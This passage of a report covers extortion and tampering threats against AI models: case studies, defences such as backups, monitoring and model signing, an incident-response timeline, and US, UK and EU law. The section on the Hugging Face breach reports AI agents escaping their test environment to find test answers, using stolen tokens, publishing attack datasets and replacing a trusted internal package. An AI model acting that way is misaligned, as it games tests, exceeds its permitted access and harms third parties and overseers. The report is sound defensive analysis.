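### Sabotaged training at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's models. The intern worked on the company's advertising technology and had access to the computers colleagues used to train their models. ByteDance disclosed the dismissal in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media.

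According to the rumours, the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models and services had not been harmed. In November, it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and asked for a public apology.

That sum is the closest thing to a price for deliberate damage to a model's training. It is more than twice Clark's highest estimate for rebuilding a specialised business model, but a claim in a lawsuit is not a measured loss. ByteDance had a reason to claim a high figure in court and a low one in public. The harm was mostly wasted computing and research time, since the company did not report releasing a model affected by the sabotage.

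An insider like this could cause trouble for a small company without planting a backdoor. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, and a team may spend weeks looking for a fault in its own code before it suspects a colleague. An insider could demand money to stop, but the team would then know that the failures were deliberate, and only a few people would have had the necessary access.

ByteDance also had to respond to rumours of tens of millions of dollars in losses, though it said the true damage was far smaller. In the formula for unproven claims, the burden of responding is part of C, the harm from the accusation alone.

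### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION released it in March 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 links in LAION-5B to suspected child sexual abuse material, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed.

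LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. The original had been public for nearly 21 months before the discovery, and the replacement came more than eight months after it.

LAION had collected those links automatically from the public web, and no attacker had planted them. The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million of the entries, too few for a spot check to find, yet LAION had to withdraw the whole list. Links to illegal images do this damage regardless of how a trained model behaves. Their publisher cannot keep distributing the dataset while it debates the evidence, whereas a company accused of hiding a backdoor can argue that nobody has shown a trigger.

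LAION could delete the links from its own list but not from copies that others had downloaded. It published information that let them clean their copies but could not force them to do so. Models already trained on the images were even harder to correct. If a publisher paid an attacker to keep quiet about such a fault, anyone with the right tools could still discover it, as the Stanford team did, and the publisher would knowingly continue to distribute illegal material.

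### An imitation OpenAI model

Criminals can release something harmful in a company's name without access to its publishing account. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, a Hugging Face account called Open-OSS imitated Privacy Filter, a model released by OpenAI. The page copied the original description almost word for word, but it told users to run a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers.

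The fake repository became the top trending item on Hugging Face and showed about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours before the site removed it. HiddenLayer thinks the figures were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the page, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The researchers found six other repositories with similar malware, several with names that resembled popular models. A different account had uploaded all six on 24 April, nearly two weeks before the report.

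Removing the page did not help anyone who had already run the program. HiddenLayer advised those users to wipe their computers and replace every password stored on them. It did not report how many people the program affected, and the download count cannot be used to work out the number.

The fake model served only to deliver malware. OpenAI had no break-in to investigate and could tell users where to find the real model. Ostrey could respond to an impostor in the same way, though fewer people would hear its warning. Paying someone not to publish a fake note-summariser would not stop another criminal from publishing one the next day. The threat is more serious when the attacker controls the real publishing account, because even users who check the name carefully will get the tainted file.

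### Whether OpenAI's agents altered anything on Hugging Face

Companies all over the world download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so an intruder who could alter them unnoticed could make an exceptionally strong tainted-artefact threat. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had escaped from their test environment and were looking for the test's answers. Nobody demanded money. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

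The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days before the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. It also said the company had checked its published software packages and found them clean. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and that no other public models or datasets were affected.

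However, the agents did put new material on the public site. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They published a dataset designed to attack Hugging Face's servers and used others to store stolen data or pass commands. In one case, they "repurposed" an existing public dataset repository to hold parts of a private archive. The report does not identify the repository's owner. Neither company reported that the agents had corrupted a model or dataset that other people relied on.

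The agents found 14 user tokens with permission to write to Hugging Face, which could have let them upload altered files under those users' names. They also changed a private copy of Hugging Face's source code and proposed adding the change to the main version, but it never became part of a release. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that access, permission to write and a change that reaches users are separate facts, and that the absence of a tainted release doesn't mean the agents lacked write access.

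The agents came closest to a tainted-artefact attack inside OpenAI, where they replaced a trusted software package in an internal store with one they controlled. A computer that requested the trusted package could have received theirs instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

Hugging Face could reassure its users quickly because it had detailed records. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions in hours, work it said would usually take days. It also had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised users to replace their own access tokens. Neither company published a figure for the cost. Ostrey would need similar records to answer an anonymous claim that somebody had altered its model. Without them, it might have to retrain the model even if nobody had altered it.

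### How long the damage lasted and what it cost

The durations in the table measure different things, because some cases involved a live system and others a file that people could download.

| Case | How the problem arose | How long it lasted | How it ended | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised edit to the system prompt | A few hours | xAI reversed the edit | No sum published |
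| Grok, July 2025 | xAI's own update | 16 hours | xAI disabled the bot and removed old code | No sum published; Turkey blocked some content |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Intruder with write access to the source code | 7 days from release to correction | Amazon issued a new version | No sum published; the code did not run |
| Storm-2139, 2024–2025 | Thieves with customers' access keys | At least 5 months | Microsoft sued and seized a website | No total published |
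| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern with access to training computers | Unconfirmed | ByteDance dismissed the intern | 8 million yuan claimed in court |
| LAION-5B, 2022–2024 | Automatic collection from the web | Nearly 21 months before discovery, then over 8 months offline | LAION released a cleaned version | No sum published |
| Imitation OpenAI model, May 2026 | Account with a misleading name | Under 18 hours | Hugging Face removed it | Unknown number of infected computers |
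| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents with stolen credentials | About 2.5 days inside | Hugging Face cut off access and rebuilt machines | No sum published |

Owners that ran the system themselves could stop the bad output within a day of the first sign of trouble. Files that had left the owner's control took longer to fix, and some copies may never be fixed.

The records contain almost no prices, so Ostrey would have to estimate L itself from the durations. Suppose its chatbot answers 3,000 questions a day, one in 50 is about the painkiller in the attacker's screenshot, and each dangerous answer costs Ostrey an average of $25,000 in claims and lost business. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows how much duration matters.

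| Time before Ostrey stops the answers | Dangerous answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 7 or 8 | About $190,000 |
| 16 hours, as in the July Grok episode | 40 | $1 million |
| 6 days, as long as the Amazon Q code went unnoticed after release | 360 | $9 million |

The $5 million loss in the earlier worked example would correspond to 200 dangerous answers, or a little over three days. If Ostrey could cut that time to three hours, with the example's other numbers unchanged, payment would be worth at most about $19,000 instead of $500,000. Automatic checks on a sample of the chatbot's answers might achieve this and cost less than a ransom. With only 40 affected patients, Ostrey could also use its logs to telephone each of them, which would be much harder with 360.

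An extortionist also gives a warning, and none of these companies had one before its incident became visible. Ostrey could spend the days before the deadline watching for the threatened answer, or it could block the subject altogether. An attacker would try to counter this by striking at an inconvenient time. Somebody edited Grok's prompt in the middle of the night in California, and much of the Hugging Face intrusion happened over a weekend. Ostrey would still be better placed than xAI was on the morning of 14 May, when nobody had told the company what to look for.

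A warning is less useful for a tainted file. If Ostrey had released its note-summariser with a hidden fault and 400 clinics had installed it, 40 would still be using the faulty version even if 90% updated promptly. Ostrey might not know which 40, and paying the attacker would not help it find out. Without knowing, it could not warn those clinics directly or work out how many patients were at risk.

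### Incidents that stay hidden

These cases include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so they probably overrepresent conspicuous failures at well-known companies. Less noticeable failures may last much longer. Researchers found the links in LAION-5B only because they searched for them, and a backdoor whose trigger nobody uses would produce no incident to report. Typical durations are therefore probably longer than most of those in the table.

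Published cases may overstate the cost of an ordinary incident, since newspapers cover a fault in Grok more than the same fault in a small clinic's chatbot. But xAI, Amazon and ByteDance can survive an incident that might bankrupt a company of Ostrey's size. Ostrey can learn something from these cases about how long a repair takes, but very little about how many customers it would lose.

The people describing the damage also had reasons to slant their accounts. Companies prefer to call an incident brief and contained, while the Amazon hacker had a reason to make the company look careless. Unusually, Hugging Face and OpenAI each published a detailed account of the same events, so outsiders can compare them. xAI is the only source on who was responsible for the May Grok edit.

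Successful extortion would be especially hard to find in public records. If a company paid an attacker not to reveal a poisoned model and the attacker kept quiet, there would be no bad output or tainted release to report. The absence of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that tainted-artefact threats have not occurred than that locking threats have not, because customers often notice when a service goes down. Some secret payments would probably still become public eventually, as they did when the Silent Ransom Group's chats leaked.

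None of the companies in the table had to decide whether to pay. If xAI had received a demand for $50,000 on the night of 14 May, it might have refused because it could restore the prompt, or it might have paid to avoid a day of headlines. Its behaviour is evidence about the cost of the damage, but not about whether it would have paid to prevent that damage.

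## Defences, incident response and the law

A company that can restore its model, shut out an intruder and reach its users has little reason to pay a ransom. It has to arrange all of this before a demand arrives, and the arrangements differ for each threat.

### Backups and limits on copying

An intruder with an administrator's password can delete any backup that the password gives access to. The main defence against a locking threat is therefore a copy on disconnected storage, or on a service that blocks deletion for a fixed period. To resume an interrupted training run, an AI company needs copies of the data, the code and the training state, which records how the training program has been adjusting each weight, as well as the weights themselves. To rebuild a chatbot, it also needs the system prompt, any adapters and the retrieval store.

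The right backup frequency depends on how much a day's work costs. If Ostrey Health spends $10,000 a day on training, a nightly copy limits the loss to about $10,000 and a weekly copy to about $70,000. Ostrey should also test its backups by restoring one now and then, because an untested backup may be incomplete. In the Dutch ransom records, backups that restored only some of the data had no measurable benefit.

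To recover from poisoning, a developer needs old copies of the model as well as recent ones. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, so monthly copies kept for two years would fill less than 400 gigabytes, which fits on one cheap disk. Deleting copies after 90 days, as in the earlier example where Ostrey could lose its clean checkpoint, would save almost nothing.

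Companies cannot recall a stolen copy of a model, so they have to prevent the theft. Encrypting the storage is not enough, because the system decrypts files for anyone with a valid login, and IBM's testers had valid logins in all seven of their scenarios. Giving fewer people permission to read the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the model store help more. With a limit of one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need 16 hours to copy Ostrey's model and 25 days to copy a 600-gigabyte model. Companies can also give suppliers less data and ask them to delete it sooner, since the thieves in the Mercor case reached the AI laboratories' information through a supplier.

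### Controlling and watching a live chatbot

The most useful defence against an output threat is to make sure that no single login can change what the chatbot says. Different people should control the prompt, the serving machines and the publishing account. Ostrey could also set its serving machines to reject any prompt that two people have not approved, because a written procedure can be bypassed, as xAI's review process for prompts was. An intruder would then have to steal two logins or take over the machines that do the checking.

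Ostrey also needs to notice bad answers quickly. In the earlier example, the chatbot gave 60 dangerous answers a day out of 3,000. If Ostrey checked a random 10% of all answers, it would find a dangerous one every four hours on average. To find one every three hours, it would have to check about 13%. It could detect the problem sooner by sending the chatbot its own questions about the riskiest drugs every few minutes, although an attacker who recognised these questions could leave the answers to them unchanged. The checks should run under a separate account so that an intruder on the serving machines cannot turn them off.

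Someone also has to be able to stop the chatbot at any hour without waiting for a manager. That decision is easier if a replacement is ready, such as a page with the clinic's telephone number.

### How model signing works

Model signing lets users check that a file came from its supposed publisher and that nobody has changed it since. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes it as a foundation for tamper-proof records of how a model was made in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Another group, the Open Source Security Foundation or OpenSSF, has published a standard format for the signatures. The process has five steps:

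1. The publisher's software computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every file in the model. Changing even one weight produces a different hash.
2. The software lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key that only the publisher should be able to use. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the publisher can log in with an email account instead of looking after a permanent key.
3. The service records the signing in a public log, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* says anyone can use to verify the signature.
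4. The publisher releases the signature with the model.
5. A user downloads both, computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed list. The user also checks who signed it.

The last check, confirming who signed the model, is easy to forget. An impostor can sign a fake model with a valid signature in their own name, so the tool described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* has the user specify the expected identity. IBM tells users of its Granite models which email address should appear.

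If Ostrey keeps its signing login separate from its publishing account, a thief who has only the publishing account can upload a doctored note-summariser but cannot sign it as Ostrey. Only clinics that check signatures would reject the file. A thief who also steals the signing login can produce a valid signature, but it will appear in the public log, where Ostrey can watch for signatures it did not make.

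A signature does not show that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. If a contractor poisoned Ostrey's training data in March and Ostrey signed the finished model in August, the signature correctly identifies Ostrey as the publisher of a poisoned model. Automatic signing can make this worse. Amazon's build system put the hacker's instruction into an official release of its coding assistant, and a system that signed every release would have signed that one too. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing tool and sells model scanners, asks whether signed models still need scanning. They do, though a scan cannot rule out a backdoor either.

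Signing still limits what Ostrey has to investigate after an anonymous claim of poisoning. If the released file matches its signature, nobody changed it after release, so any poisoning happened earlier. Records of where each batch of data came from then matter most, because Ostrey can use them to find the batches that a suspect supplier could have altered.

### The first day after an output threat

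Suppose Ostrey receives an email on Tuesday with a screenshot of its chatbot recommending a fatal dose of a painkiller. The sender demands $200,000 by Friday.

| Time | What Ostrey does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 8:10 | A manager telephones the head of security, since the intruder may be reading the company's email | |
| 8:30 | Engineers copy the logs, the live prompt and the list of recent logins to separate storage | |
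| 9:15 | They search the logs for the conversation in the screenshot | The chatbot really gave that answer, at 2:40 a.m. |
| 9:40 | They compare the live prompt and weights with the approved copies | Both match, but an administrator's account changed the prompt at 2:38 and restored it at 2:46 |
| 10:00 | They block questions about drug doses and show the clinics' telephone number instead | |
| 11:00 | They cancel every administrator's password, session and access key at once | Someone created an unfamiliar access key on Sunday |
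| 14:00 | They rebuild the serving machines from approved files | |
| 15:00 | They look for patients who saw a dangerous answer | Nobody else asked about the painkiller in those eight minutes |
| 16:00 | They check the publishing account | It contains no new files |
| 17:30 | Directors decide whether to pay | |

Restarting a suspect machine erases its memory, which may hold the best evidence of how the intruder got in. Engineers often want to restart immediately, but they can instead disconnect the machine from users and leave it running. If the chatbot were giving patients dangerous answers, Ostrey should disconnect it before collecting evidence.

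Cancelling all the credentials at once matters because an intruder who loses one login may use another to create a third. Changing only the passwords would have left the Sunday access key working.

If the intruder had uploaded a tampered note-summariser, Ostrey would also have had to withdraw it and warn the clinics that downloaded it. The warning should include the hashes of the good and bad versions so that clinics can check which one they have. To reach them, Ostrey would need to have collected their addresses beforehand, for instance by asking users to register for safety notices.

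On the earlier figures, paying was worth up to $500,000 to Ostrey in the morning but only up to $50,000 after the clean-up, so the $200,000 demand that had first looked reasonable was too high by the evening. If the engineers had not found how the intruder got in, paying might still have looked worthwhile. Even then, Ostrey would have gained nothing by paying on Tuesday, because it could keep investigating until Friday.

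### When to take the chatbot offline

Ostrey blocked one subject, though it could have shut down the whole chatbot. A shutdown would have protected patients more reliably, but it would also have given the attacker the disruption that the email threatened. If Ostrey closes its service whenever it receives a frightening email, anyone can close it by sending one.

Suppose each day offline costs Ostrey $40,000. If its monitoring is good enough to stop dangerous answers within three hours, an attack would cost about $190,000, so a one-day shutdown saves money only if the chance of an attack that day is above about 21%. If stopping the answers would take 16 hours, the loss would be $1 million and the threshold would fall to 4%. Better monitoring therefore lets a company stay open under threat. These thresholds leave out the harm to patients, which is a reason to shut down even when the chance of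 an attack is lower.

Companies can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown. For Ostrey, this could be a log entry showing that somebody had changed the prompt, but not a screenshot alone. Blocking only the dangerous subject is also less disruptive than a shutdown, but it only helps if the attacker has been honest about which subject that is.

### When an attacker fills a dataset with illegal images

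An attacker could put images of child sexual abuse into a company's training data and then threaten to report the company for having them. The usual advice to preserve evidence is risky in this case, because copying the images may itself be a crime.

US federal law punishes people who knowingly possess such images. A company that collected them unknowingly is in a different position from one that keeps them after finding out, and a company may find out from the extortionist's email. Federal law gives a defence to people who promptly destroy the images or report them to the police, but only if they had fewer than three, so a company with a thousand poisoned images could not rely on it. Paying for silence would not help, because the company would still have the images and would now know about them.

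The safest response is to disconnect the dataset, stop staff from opening or copying the files, and ask a lawyer and the police what to preserve. Engineers can usually record hashes, file names and upload logs without looking at the pictures. Child-protection organisations keep hash lists of known abuse images, which a company can use to screen data before storing it.

A storage service that blocks deletions protects a dataset from ransomware, but it also prevents the owner from removing illegal images from the backup. A company that collects pictures from strangers should screen them before the first backup and agree with its storage provider on a procedure for emergency deletion.

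### Official guidance

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, gives the fullest official advice on poisoning. The agencies recommend keeping a signed record of every change to the data, in which people can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. They say software should check the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database, and if the check fails, the owner should abort the run and audit the data. They also suggest that companies ask suppliers to certify that datasets and models contain no known compromised data, although a supplier cannot rule out a backdoor it doesn't know about.

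The agencies say that adding clean data can make a model "forget" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' 250-document study, published a few months later, casts doubt on this. The agencies also suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from natural changes in its input, while abrupt ones point to an attacker. That rule would catch someone who edited Ostrey's prompt overnight, but it would miss a backdoor that nobody had triggered yet.

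In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary advice for developers of highly capable AI agents. It covers many of the steps in Ostrey's first day, including collecting evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting and telling affected parties. However, it applies to agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. Under a footnote, actions caused by an adversary's prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so an output threat falls outside its main subject. The older NIST definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote, fits such a threat better because it includes an imminent threat to the integrity of a system.

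In December 2026, CISA issued further guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents more quickly (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). It covers AI as the attacker rather than the target. Companies can use all this advice to prevent or repair the damage from an output threat, but the agencies have not published specific advice on negotiating over one.

### US law on extortion and damage to computers

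Section 1030(a)(7) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to send certain threats or demands across state or national borders with intent to extort money. It clearly covers locking and leak threats. It applies to threats to damage a protected computer (in practice, almost any computer on the internet), to steal information from one, or to expose information already stolen from one. It also applies to demands for money over damage that the attacker caused to make the extortion possible.

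The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a threat to change a model's behaviour if that change counts as damage. The statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. The closest known precedent is the case of Matthew Keys, who helped hackers get into the system behind the *Los Angeles Times* website, where one of them altered an article. Keys argued that this was not damage because the newspaper had not permanently lost the original. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and held that posting an altered version and making the original temporarily unavailable were enough.

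By that reasoning, replacing Ostrey's prompt or weights would count as damage even if Ostrey could restore them in minutes. No known court decision has applied the definition to a model, but a prompt is data in much the same way that an article is. An insider could also be guilty. In *United States v. Michael Thomas*, another appeals court upheld the conviction of an employee who had deleted backups and other files, even though his job gave him access to them.

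Some output and tainted-artefact threats fit this law less well. Someone who gets a shocking answer from a chatbot by clever wording, and threatens to publish it, may not have damaged anything. Someone who poisons a web page they own has not broken into the developer's computer, and a court would have to decide whether the later effect on the model counted as damage to that computer. Someone who falsely claims to have poisoned a model months ago, and offers to keep quiet, is not threatening to cause damage. Such a person could still be prosecuted under a different federal law, section 875(d), which covers extortionate threats to harm someone's reputation.

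Threatening a future attack can be a crime under the computer-fraud provision even if the sender is bluffing. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Threatening to Damage a Computer*, prosecutors have to prove the threat and the intent to extort, but not that the sender could have carried out the attack.

### Sanctions and the UK's reporting plans

Paying a ransom can break the law. The US Treasury can penalise an American company that pays someone under sanctions, even if the company did not know who was behind the demand. In its 2021 advice on ransomware, the Treasury said it would treat a prompt report to law enforcement and full cooperation as an important reason for leniency. A victim who receives an anonymous email about a chatbot has little to check against a sanctions list, so reporting the demand is especially useful as protection against a penalty.

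*UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that payments that breach sanctions are also illegal in Britain. But the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of the cyber sanctions only in 2026, which raises doubts about how much the rules deter anyone.

Britain also plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The government announced the plan on 3 December 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), and intends to legislate through a National Security Bill. Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and report again after 28 days. An earlier plan, which Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026) describes as a "payment prevention regime", would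 have made other victims tell officials before paying so that the government could block some payments. The December announcement left out this requirement, and victims would disclose payments only afterwards.

It is unclear whether these rules would apply to an output threat. The Cabinet Office describes ransomware as malicious software that encrypts or steals data. Someone who edits Ostrey's prompt with a stolen login may use no malicious software and take no data. Unless the bill defines ransomware more broadly, a hospital that could not pay to unlock its files might still be free to pay someone not to corrupt its chatbot. Sanctions law does not have this gap because it depends on who receives the money, whatever the payment is for.

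### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of the pre-trained models they build on. Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died.

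An incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as death, serious injury to health or serious damage to property. Ostrey would have to report the incident if a patient took the fatal dose, but this duty would not cover an extortionist's email or a dangerous answer that Ostrey caught before anyone acted on it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The European Parliament expects the law to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes mainly gave Brussels more time. The EU has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, since 2 August 2026. The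 developers of the most powerful of these models must protect them against intruders and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Ostrey might have to meet the developer's duties even if another company trained its model. Mills notes that a company takes on those duties when it rebrands or substantially changes someone else's high-risk system, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

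### Whether governments should ban payments

Supporters of a ban on ransom payments say that criminals attack for money and will look elsewhere if they cannot get any. The British government makes this argument for a ban covering hospitals, councils and schools. It estimates that cyberattacks cost UK organisations almost £15 billion a year. Dey and Lahiri's model, described earlier, supports a ban in some circumstances. Public bodies are also an obvious place to start because state and local governments paid unusually often in the Sophos survey.

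Opponents of a ban on ransom payments point to the people who would suffer while a victim refused to pay. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* cites the attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, in which a delayed test result contributed to a patient's death. Ransom negotiators at the security firm Sygnia told TechRepublic that some attackers might respond to a ban with more aggressive or personal threats. One negotiator, Guy Segal, called never paying "a privilege that governments can afford". Britain's Home Office has acknowledged that small businesses without insurance or specialist help could suffer most from new restrictions.

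A partial ban may not deter attacks on the organisations it covers. Many criminals attack whatever they can get into, and the British government does not plan to publish a full list of the infrastructure companies covered, so a gang may not know that its victim is banned from paying. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom* also raises the question of whether gangs would attack suppliers instead. If British hospitals used Ostrey's chatbot, an attacker could send the demand to Ostrey, which might still be allowed to pay.

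Neither side has strong evidence about what a ban on ransom payments would do. The £15 billion estimate shows that cyberattacks are expensive, but it doesn't show whether a ban would reduce them. The Synnovis death shows that disruption can kill, but paying might not have restored the tests in time. For several years, North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransoms, but no known study has separated the effect of those bans from that of other changes.

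The patient safety argument is weaker for output threats than for locking threats. A hospital with encrypted records may have no quick way to recover them without paying, whereas one with a threatened chatbot can switch it off and have staff answer the questions. But a ban that covers only encrypted and stolen data could make threats against chatbots relatively more attractive to criminals, because hospitals could still pay in those cases.
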